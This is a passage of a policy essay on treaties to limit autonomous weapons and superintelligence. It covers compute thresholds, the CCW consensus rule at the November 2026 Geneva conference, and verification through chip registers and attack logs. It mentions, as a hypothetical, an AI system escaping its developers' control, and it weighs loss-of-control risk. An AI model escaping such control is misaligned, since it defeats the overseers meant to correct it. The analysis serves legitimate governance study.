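In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, compared how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the data were consistent with anything from five months to fourteen. The table shows what this rate would mean for a treaty that permanently fixed its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Each figure is how many times the limit a developer would have had to use in the treaty's first year to match a model trained at the limit later.

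| Years after the treaty | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 8 | 28 |
| 4 | 11 | 64 | 780 |

At the central estimate, a legal run after two years would match a first-year run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more compute than it took to train either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. After four years it would match a first-year run of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep permitted models no better than at the start, the parties would have to cut the limit to about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP by then. A few months later, a run small enough to need no approval would match one at the original Strict Threshold. The table extends a past trend, which could slow, particularly if large experiments became illegal. It is also based only on how well models predict text, not on how dangerous they are.

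To remedy this, Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect and would restrict research on better training methods. Lowering a threshold could be difficult, because each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the rules, and a government that regretted signing could oppose the change.

The research restrictions bring back the vagueness that the numbers were meant to remove. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions would apply narrowly, to research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines the agreement. But the same discovery often serves several purposes. A method that halves the cost of training a translation program may also halve the cost of training something much more general, even if its inventor was thinking only of translation. Regulators would have to judge research by its likely use, much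 like asking what a drone was "designed" to do. The delegates in Geneva rejected that test for drones. Judging by capability instead would not help here, because a training method has no capability of its own until someone uses it.

### Jet engines in 1925

Some critics think the whole exercise is premature. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of the methods behind modern AI, argued in a May 2024 post on X that researchers need at least the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently works out how to control machines much smarter than people. He compared the urgency to a demand in 1925 for ways to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody had yet invented the turbojet, and jets became safe later through decades of careful engineering and gradual improvement.

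LeCun was writing about research on control, not a ban, but the comparison applies at least as well to a ban. Legislators in 1925 could not have written a sensible law on jet airliners because they would have had to guess what mattered. A wrong guess might have prevented a useful technology or missed its dangerous part.

One reply is that a government can limit something without being able to describe what it may lead to. Parliament could have capped the power of aircraft engines in 1925 and so prevented jets without knowing what a jet was. The compute threshold works the same way. But LeCun's point still partly holds, since such a cap would also have prevented every safe airliner built since. The threshold also depends on superintelligence needing a lot of computation. If it comes from a method that uses little, the threshold would restrict ordinary AI without preventing superintelligence.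 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new development methods could make their agreement less effective.

Scher and colleagues have a stronger reply to the point about gradual improvement. Engineers made jets safe by studying crashes, which they could do because no crash threatened humanity as a whole. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of control to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, the method that worked for aircraft is not available. The term "superintelligence" would be no clearer, but regulators would have to respond to its vagueness differently. A regulator who cannot say where the danger begins can wait until the answer is clear, or can draw the line early and accept that it will prohibit some harmless things. Waiting is sensible only if the first mistakes are survivable, and LeCun and Scher disagree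 about that far more than about the definition.

The definition would probably cause less trouble in negotiating a superintelligence ban than it caused in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, because diplomats could start with a compute threshold and adjust it. It would cause more trouble after the ban was agreed. A definition of autonomous weapons that covers the Harpy today would still cover it in ten years, but a compute threshold would need renegotiating every year or two, and governments that wanted to end the ban would have a chance to block each change.

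## The consensus rule and the choice of forum

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 could have blocked even a definition that every delegation liked. Many people who followed the November 2026 conference blame this rule for how it ended. Max Tegmark wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that the rule "has led to an empty agreement". The rule explains why there is no treaty, but it explains much less about why the states that build autonomous weapons accept no limits on them.

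### How one objection stops a text

In the CCW, consensus means that no party objects. The chair presents a proposal, asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares it adopted. A government that dislikes the text cannot be outvoted. It can either object, which blocks the text, or stay silent, which counts as accepting it.

The parties need consensus to adopt an agenda, to give the expert group a mandate, and to act on whatever the group sends back. The group needs it too. Its 2023 mandate, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), required it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". Opponents of a treaty can therefore block it at any of these steps.

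Many other international bodies let a majority settle disputes about procedure, and sometimes substance, but the CCW does not (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

The consensus requirement is demanding. If each of *n* parties independently has a probability *q* of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

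| Chance that each party objects | 2 parties | 20 parties | 128 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 90% | 53% |
| 1% | 98% | 82% | 28% |
| 5% | 90% | 36% | 0.1% |

With 128 parties, a text that each government is 99% likely to tolerate still fails about seven times in ten.

In practice, though, some parties are more likely to object than others, and their objections are not independent. Suppose that 123 parties would never object and five military powers each have an even chance of objecting. The average party then has about a 2% chance of objecting. If all 128 parties had that chance independently, the text would pass 8% of the time. If only the five might object, it passes 3% of the time when they decide separately and half the time when they always act together. So the number of parties matters less than how many have a serious reason to object and whether they share that reason.

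The model also treats the text as fixed. In practice the chair keeps rewriting it until nobody objects, so the CCW adopts texts far more often than the table implies, but the rewriting weakens them. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the expert group's draft in September 2026 and took out a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The group then adopted its report.

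Once one government has objected, others that dislike the text can stay silent and avoid the blame, so there may be more opponents than objections.

### The week of 16 November

Supporters of a treaty came to the review conference with two proposals. The seven states that had asked for negotiations wanted three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a slower timetable on 23 October. It allowed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a "draft protocol" by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Early in the week, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported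 a one-year deadline.

Russia held up the opening day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States later countered by proposing a five-year process towards optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), which carries an NPR report.

Russia's objection was about observers. The European Union has attended as an observer since 1995 because it is not a state, and it has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. According to Løvold, Russia's conditions were that observers would speak only in one slot at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", and that the whole slot would stop if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected to the conditions. The previous week, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had ended without an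 agenda because of the same dispute.

On Monday 16 November it stopped the main conference before noon. *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, in The Straits Times, reported that six hours later the president, Julien Thöni, was still looking for a way out of "our current procedural impasse", while Russia's representative promised "full, positive and constructive support". Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or its rules of procedure. Delegates spent most of the week in closed informal meetings, which excluded states that had not joined the convention. On the last day the delegation of Egypt, one of those states, shouted at the president in protest, according to a Guardian report relayed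 in Romanian by Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*.

Russia's complaint may have been partly genuine. Rauf thinks many delegations increasingly see the EU as a "disruptive actor", because it speaks strongly about Ukraine and says relatively little about Gaza. But all 27 EU members are parties to the CCW and could have criticised Russia themselves, so the rule Russia wanted would have given it little protection. Russia did gain a delay, which suited a government that would later refuse to negotiate at all.

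The mandate itself got weaker in stages. Løvold followed the changes from Thursday to Saturday:

| When | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| 23 October (Schialer's proposal) | Negotiate, with a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" (all still in dispute) |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, adding rules "where appropriate" |
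| Friday night, first change | Work towards a "protocol", without the word "framework" |
| Friday night, second change | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Friday night, third change | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
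| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Less partisan accounts support the beginning and end of this sequence. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that AFP saw a draft proposing a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law, which matches Friday afternoon's version. Thöni's remark about the word "negotiate", reported by Yeni Şafak, fits the last change. Politico's account of the final decision, relayed in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), also has "elaborate" and doesn't mention a legally binding instrument. Rauf too says that Russia insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions", but he spoke after Løvold had published and may have relied on him. The evidence for the changes during Friday night comes from Løvold alone, though they are consistent with the drafts before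 and after them.

By two in the morning the text had lost its commitment to a protocol, before the final objections that reportedly came from Russia. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, which is close to what Friday night's drafts describe. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. So Russia seems to have removed "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but several governments, including some of Russia's harshest critics, helped to remove "protocol".

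Diplomats disagreed about how isolated Russia was. One told AFP that only a single delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said that nobody was innocent and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. Diplomats also told the Guardian that the American delegation had looked for a text everyone could accept, while the Russians had not acted in good faith. These accounts could all be true, because a government that would have objected to "negotiate" had no need to say so while Russia was already objecting.

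Supporters of a treaty could have blocked the weak mandate, since the consensus rule gives them a veto too. In October Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". But Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. A failed conference would have left autonomous weapons legal, which is roughly what the opponents wanted. The veto is therefore far more useful to governments that are content with the status quo.

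### Ways round the rule

The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counts as backing negotiations are enough under Article 8 to convene a conference on a new protocol. But by custom that conference would also work by consensus, so Russia could block progress from the start.

Supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for international arms sales, did this after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that worked by consensus. Within a week the Assembly had adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly can also convene a negotiating conference that takes votes, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Tegmark urges frustrated states to take autonomous weapons "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He does not name one, but the General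 Assembly is the obvious candidate, since 163 states voted there in October for negotiations.

The other route is a stand-alone treaty among willing states. The CCW had restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them, and it never banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018) attributes both outcomes to the consensus rule. Groups of states then negotiated a ban on mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008, the second through the Oslo Process. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" for autonomous weapons on that model. She told Norwegian radio before the conference that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW.

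Amnesty International was already making this proposal after the failed conference of 2021, when it called on "committed states" to take the lead and counted 68 countries in favour of a legal instrument. Five years later the instrument has more supporters, but nobody has started negotiations outside the CCW. Rauf thinks that whether states do so now depends on what the CCW produces by 2028 and, if it produces little, on whether the majority has the will to leave. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait two more years.

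### What a vote could not do

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, whether negotiators adopted its text by consensus or by vote. In 2017, 122 states voted for the ban on nuclear weapons and one voted against, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all stayed out of the ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In 2023 the United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions, which parties to the 2008 ban may not do.

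If the CCW had voted in November and the majority had won, the expert group would have negotiated a protocol, perhaps by 2028, and perhaps a hundred states would have joined. The United States, Russia and Israel almost certainly would not have, and it is doubtful that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey would have. Most of the states bound by the protocol would have had few autonomous weapons to give up. Ukraine might have been an exception. The Guardian listed it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, and few countries have more experience of drone warfare. China, which the newspaper put in the same group, would probably have waited to see how strict the text was.

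The opponents could simply have declined to join a treaty, but they tried hard to stop one, probably because it would have constrained them even if they stayed out. Allies that joined might have refused to host the weapons, supply parts for them or take part in operations that used them. Other governments could have cited the treaty after every strike, and over many years widespread practice can become customary law, which can bind states that never signed. States that abstain also sometimes join later. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and joined it in 2020.

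A vote would have produced a treaty, and the treaty might slowly have made it harder for states to stay outside it, but it would not have limited American or Russian drones in 2028. Campaigners are right to blame the consensus rule for the lack of a treaty, but what the military powers want has more to do with why these weapons remain unrestrained.

The majority's behaviour supports this reading. States that wanted a treaty could have left the CCW at any point since 2014, but they stayed, probably because they thought a treaty without the main builders was worth much less. They gained something by staying, since Russia and the United States accepted a common description of autonomous weapons in September, and it is hard to imagine either doing that in a forum it was boycotting. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, from a Canadian peace group that belongs to the campaign, credits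 the CCW as an "incubator" for the two-tier approach, but also calls the result "well-intentioned paralysis". The consensus rule kept the builders in the talks but also let them limit what was agreed.

The case against the consensus rule is strongest for procedural decisions. The dispute over whether the EU could speak did not involve any government's weapons. A majority vote on Monday morning would have settled it and left the conference its full week, with time to review how states apply the existing protocols on mines and explosive remnants.

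### A ban with no fixed forum

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can still choose who has to agree to it, because nobody has chosen a forum yet. The weapons talks lack this advantage because they have been tied to the CCW's consensus rule since their first step in 2013.

They could also begin with far fewer states. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that some autonomous weapons are "easy to purchase or even to create", even for criminal groups, so a treaty on them needs wide membership to work well. Training a leading AI model takes computing power that few companies own, nearly all of them American or Chinese, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with those two countries. In the table above, if each party has a 5% chance of objecting, two parties agree 90% of the time and 128 almost never do.

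But Washington and Beijing are each far more than 5% likely to object. If each has a 50% chance of accepting a ban, which is a generous assumption, and they decide independently, both will accept 25% of the time. In a forum of 128 parties, where the other 126 each have a 1% chance of objecting, the chance of consensus falls to 7%. Choosing the smaller forum would more than triple the chance of consensus, but no choice of forum can raise it above 25%. If the American government is certain to refuse, the chance is zero in any forum.

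A small forum also protects against quarrels like the one over the EU's speaking rights, because fewer governments can block the talks over an unrelated issue. But the United States and China have many disputes, including over tariffs, Taiwan and American controls on chip exports, and either could make progress on AI conditional on a concession elsewhere.

The usual way around the consensus rule for weapons treaties is to go ahead without the holdouts, but this would help much less with superintelligence. An autonomous weapons treaty among a hundred states would still govern those states' armies and could protect civilians from them. A superintelligence ban without the United States and China would mostly prohibit projects that nobody in its member states could carry out. And if supporters of a ban are right about loss of control, a single builder outside the treaty could cause the disaster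 for everyone inside it.

Advanced chips are a partial exception, because making them requires machines from a few suppliers, and the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines is Dutch. A treaty that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in principle deny this equipment to a builder that never signed. But these governments rely on the United States for their security, or on both the United States and China for much of their trade, and defying either would hurt them badly. They seem more likely to help enforce an American decision than to pressure the United States into making one.

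The consensus rule would therefore be a smaller obstacle to a ban on superintelligence than it was to a ban on autonomous weapons, and negotiators could avoid it by choosing their forum well. A major power's refusal would be a bigger obstacle, because a treaty on autonomous weapons can still be useful without the United States, but a ban on superintelligence can't. The British prime minister's plan for a compact at the 2027 G20 summit faces both problems, since the G20 adopts its declarations by consensus and its 21 members include the United States and China.

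### Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A day later, the Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

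An incident channel fits the confidence-building stage that Scher and colleagues would start with. For instance, it would let one side warn the other that an AI system had escaped its developers' control, before either mistook the system's actions for an attack. It does not require either side to build less. Trump had promised three days earlier to encourage superintelligence, so the American name for the dialogue is no sign that Washington wants to restrain the technology.

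Trump and Xi met again at the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, in the same week as the Geneva conference. The United States said they had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Guardian reporting relayed by RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3. They announced no commitment, and the reported discussion did not mention superintelligence. American diplomats in Geneva still declined to accept a binding treaty that week.

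A slightly firmer precedent came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want AI to make that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing, and the statement came with no means of checking compliance. Still, in one meeting the two leaders produced a sentence about human control that 128 parties would probably have spent years negotiating. The two governments could move quickly if both came to fear losing control of their own AI systems, but the talks so far do not show that either does.

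### States that stay out

The mine ban does nothing to outsiders except encourage them to join. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could use export controls and sanctions against outsiders and, if those failed, disrupt a prohibited project by other means, which would almost certainly be sabotage or force.

The difference arises because countries outside a superintelligence ban could gain a great deal from everyone else's restraint. A country outside the mine ban keeps a weapon it can use against its neighbours, whereas one outside a superintelligence ban could invite in every company the ban had closed down, along with their researchers and investors. Without penalties, each new member would make staying out more profitable for the remaining countries.

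Export controls and sanctions raise few legal problems, because states are mostly free to choose their trading partners, but the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. A treaty between two countries cannot change that for a third. The coalition could argue that it was defending itself against an existential threat, but many governments would reject this, particularly if the threat were a data centre that had not yet harmed anyone. They might also ask why the two countries that had done most to create the danger should decide who else may build.

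The Security Council offers a more legitimate route. Unlike the General Assembly, it can impose obligations on every UN member, including those that haven't signed the relevant treaty. In 2004 it required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. If the United States and China agreed on a ban, they could ask the Council to make its central rules universal. Russia, Britain and France could each veto this, so the two would still have to persuade Russia not to block it. This route is closed for autonomous weapons because two of the five permanent members voted against even starting negotiations.

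None of these measures would work against the United States or China. Andrea Miotti's plan to use Western control of advanced chips might deter a small state that has to import every chip, but China designs and makes its own AI chips, and it would have good reason to make more if the West cut off the supply. A ban enforced by withholding chips would work much better if China joined the coalition and helped withhold them.

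## Checking whether states comply

A state that joins a ban can still cheat, so the other members will want a way to check on it. For autonomous weapons, nobody has found a reliable way to do this before an attack happens.

### One drone, two programs

A drone with a camera, an explosive charge and a processor that can recognise vehicles could run a program that sends video to a pilot and waits for an order to attack, or one that chooses a target and dives. An inspector would see the same machine in both cases. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that a pilot normally controls. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* likewise treats the hardware as a platform and the software as what determines how the weapon behaves.

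Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. He expects armies to reject inspections of the drone's software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed them, they could upload a different version once the inspectors had left.

Nuclear inspectors once faced a similar problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. Inspectors trying to tell apart two programs on the same chip would have nothing comparable to measure.

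A ban on all armed drones, piloted or not, would avoid the difficulty, because inspectors can see bomb bays, weapon mounts and guns. Altmann thinks it would be the best rule for both security and verification. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and he does not expect those countries to give them up.

### Recording every attack

In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack. The scheme in Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, which Altmann refined in 2024, works as follows:

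1. The control station saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, runs the saved data through a hash function. This turns a file of any size into a short code. If anyone changes one bit of the file, the code no longer matches, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The box stores the code with the time of the order.
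3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes from time to time. The army keeps the recordings, so the inspectors learn nothing about its tactics.
5. Months later, the organisation selects some attacks, asks for the recordings and computes the codes again.

If the codes match, nobody has altered the recordings. If the order came before the shot and the weapon holds the station's code, the weapon and the station were in contact during the attack. The organisation could check attacks at random or pick suspicious ones, such as those where a weapon reacted too fast for a person or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly direct. Altmann estimates that this would add almost no cost, since armies already record their remote attacks.

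A matching code shows that a recording is unaltered, but the recording could still mislead. For example, an army could film an operator who presses a button whenever the software prompts him. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to judge each target without relying on machine recognition, but a video of someone's hands cannot show that a commander did so.

The scheme also needs a working radio link, and armies want autonomy partly because enemies jam those links. If jamming starts just after a lawful order, the station's code never reaches the weapon and the attack looks like a violation. An army that cheated could blame jamming for every missing code.

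A one-way drone destroys its glass box when it explodes, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station before the attack and that the station compute both codes. All the evidence would then come from one side's station, with no independent check from the weapon. He acknowledges that these rules still need work and that nobody has systematically studied how an army might cheat.

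The number of weapons would also make compliance hard to check. Every remotely operated weapon would need registration and regular inspection, and Kallenborn says Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. A drone that an army never registered would have no box.

### Examining the drone

Kallenborn would rely more on what investigators can recover from the battlefield. A wrecked drone may contain flight logs, images and video. A drone with no means of receiving orders probably attacked by itself, while one with no chip suited to AI probably didn't. Many drones have both a receiver and such a chip, so a person may or may not have chosen their targets. Hundreds of drones attacking together suggest that nobody was flying each one, though drones following preset GPS routes can look much the same. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves,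 and investigators often have no known example to compare them with.

Evidence of an autonomous attack can be inconclusive, as with the suspected one by Kargu-2 drones in Libya. Turkey's head of defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the capability.

A treaty could also require physical limits. The World Economic Forum (2022) published a proposal to build piloted drones with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit. A software update could not add the connection, and an inspector could check that it was missing. This would work best for drones that launch missiles or drop bombs, because a drone that dives into its target needs only steering software and a fuse that detonates on contact. An army could also wire in the connection after the inspection.

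None of these methods would catch every violation, but they might not need to. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that routine inspections and national intelligence would reveal any cheating large enough to threaten another state's security. Powerful autonomous weapons need a lot of development and testing, which is hard to hide. That argument is stronger for a new submarine than for new software on drones an army already owns by the thousand, especially if the army can test the software in a war.

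### Whether verification held up the talks

Delegates in Geneva hardly discussed how to verify compliance. Governments there argued mostly about existing law, definitions and timing. In 2024, Altmann found it striking that verification had played such a small part compared with earlier arms control. An American commission on AI and national security called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for technical means of verifying it.

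Opponents were probably not hiding a worry about verification, because governments have tended to do the reverse. Altmann writes that officials in past debates sometimes called an agreement unverifiable to avoid arguing openly against arms control. Better technical answers don't always help. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, partly over verification. The government then commissioned the National Academies to study the technical problems, and they reported in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty.

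Several weapons bans have no inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers, and say that states regularly respect these bans. For landmines and cluster munitions, states report on their own compliance and a non-governmental monitor checks the reports. So governments could have agreed to a treaty on autonomous weapons without working out how to verify compliance.

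It is less certain that states would have complied with a ban. An army gains very little by secretly keeping expanding bullets, but secretly preparing autonomous swarms might win it a battle. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The difficulty of verification did little to stop the talks on autonomous weapons, but if the United States signed a treaty, it would probably become a serious obstacle in the Senate, where ratification takes a two-thirds vote.

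### What inspectors could count

An AI model is software too, and inspectors could not tell from its weights how dangerous it is. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement, and that research into how models work internally is not mature enough to produce evidence every expert would accept. Supporters of a superintelligence ban therefore propose checking the equipment used to train models.

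AI chips are easier to find because few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory the chips use. The main exception is China's own supply chain.

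Large numbers of chips also need a lot of electricity. One Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs substations and transmission lines, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A state could disguise it as another kind of site that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter.

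Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared checking compliance with AI treaties to verification under three kinds of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have managed successfully. The preparations are substantial. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments would have to start inspections early with an incomplete system, so that they could close its gaps quickly when they chose to.

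### From registration to response

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues describes the most detailed system of this kind. They support the ban, so they may be optimistic about what is feasible, and they call their numbers guesses.

Within 120 days, each state would find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility, or register the facility where it already stands. The register would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and states would update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials had watched their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap and then repair them.

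Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the declared facility. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council governing the agreement could cap yearly production so that no state could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

Inspectors would check what the chips at declared facilities were doing, using cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so a facility with slow cables could run existing models but not train large ones. If inspectors could not be sure what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

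Before a training run in the monitored band between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would submit its code, data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. The inspectors could request copies of the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

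To catch violations outside declared facilities, the draft would protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum, and let inspectors interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. A state that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

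But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so as drafted, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two powers' own intelligence agencies, and a veto would look suspicious, but it would still block the inspection.

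A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then impose extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the project, and the others would agree in advance not to treat a measured attack as aggression. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting such an attack on its own territory.

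### What works now

The table gives the draft's estimates for clusters of different sizes, assuming 2025 training methods and chips running at about half their full speed.

| H100s | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
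| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

Existing tools would deal with the top two rows. Satellites, sales records and power data can locate large data centres, and people can inspect them or confirm that the chips are off. The draft would give states 120 days to register the clusters in the bottom row, but Scher and colleagues expect this to take until the second year.

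Ideally each chip would report what it was doing so that inspectors could visit less often, but the mechanisms for this still have to be built. A 2024 study by Onni Aarne and others estimated that mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues kept that estimate because they knew of no significant progress. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips could take another year or two. Until then, the system would depend on foreign inspectors working inside American and Chinese data centres, some of which handle military secrets. Article VII of the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, where a government would be most likely to hide something.

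Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that states will not be able to shut down each other's chips remotely. He argues that a great power's main reason to comply would then be to protect its reputation. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements, such as mutual off switches or chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing a licence, but leave them out of the draft, which uses milder deterrents.

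### Ways round a compute limit

A state could cheat without a giant data centre. In a year, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 30 times the draft's limit and roughly eight times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. At 2025 prices the chips would cost around $31 million. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 1,000 would be at most 1% of that estimate.

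The state could also spread about the same number of chips across 63 sites, with 16 at each. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but each site would look lawful. Slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient, but better methods could remove that handicap, so the draft would restrict research on distributed training.

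Developers can improve a model after its main training by training it further on particular tasks. The draft limits this post-training to 10²³ operations. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit, and many were free to download, so inspectors could not recall them. Sixteen unregistered chips would reach the post-training limit in about 73 days, and nobody would be monitoring them. Users can also get more out of a model with better prompts, which involve no training.

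Stealing a model would avoid the computation needed to train it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than its developer used to train it. If inspectors collected copies of models, thieves would have another place to steal them from. Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before anyone produces a dangerous model, since afterwards inspectors would also have to control how people used it. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If that is no longer true, checking training runs will not be enough.

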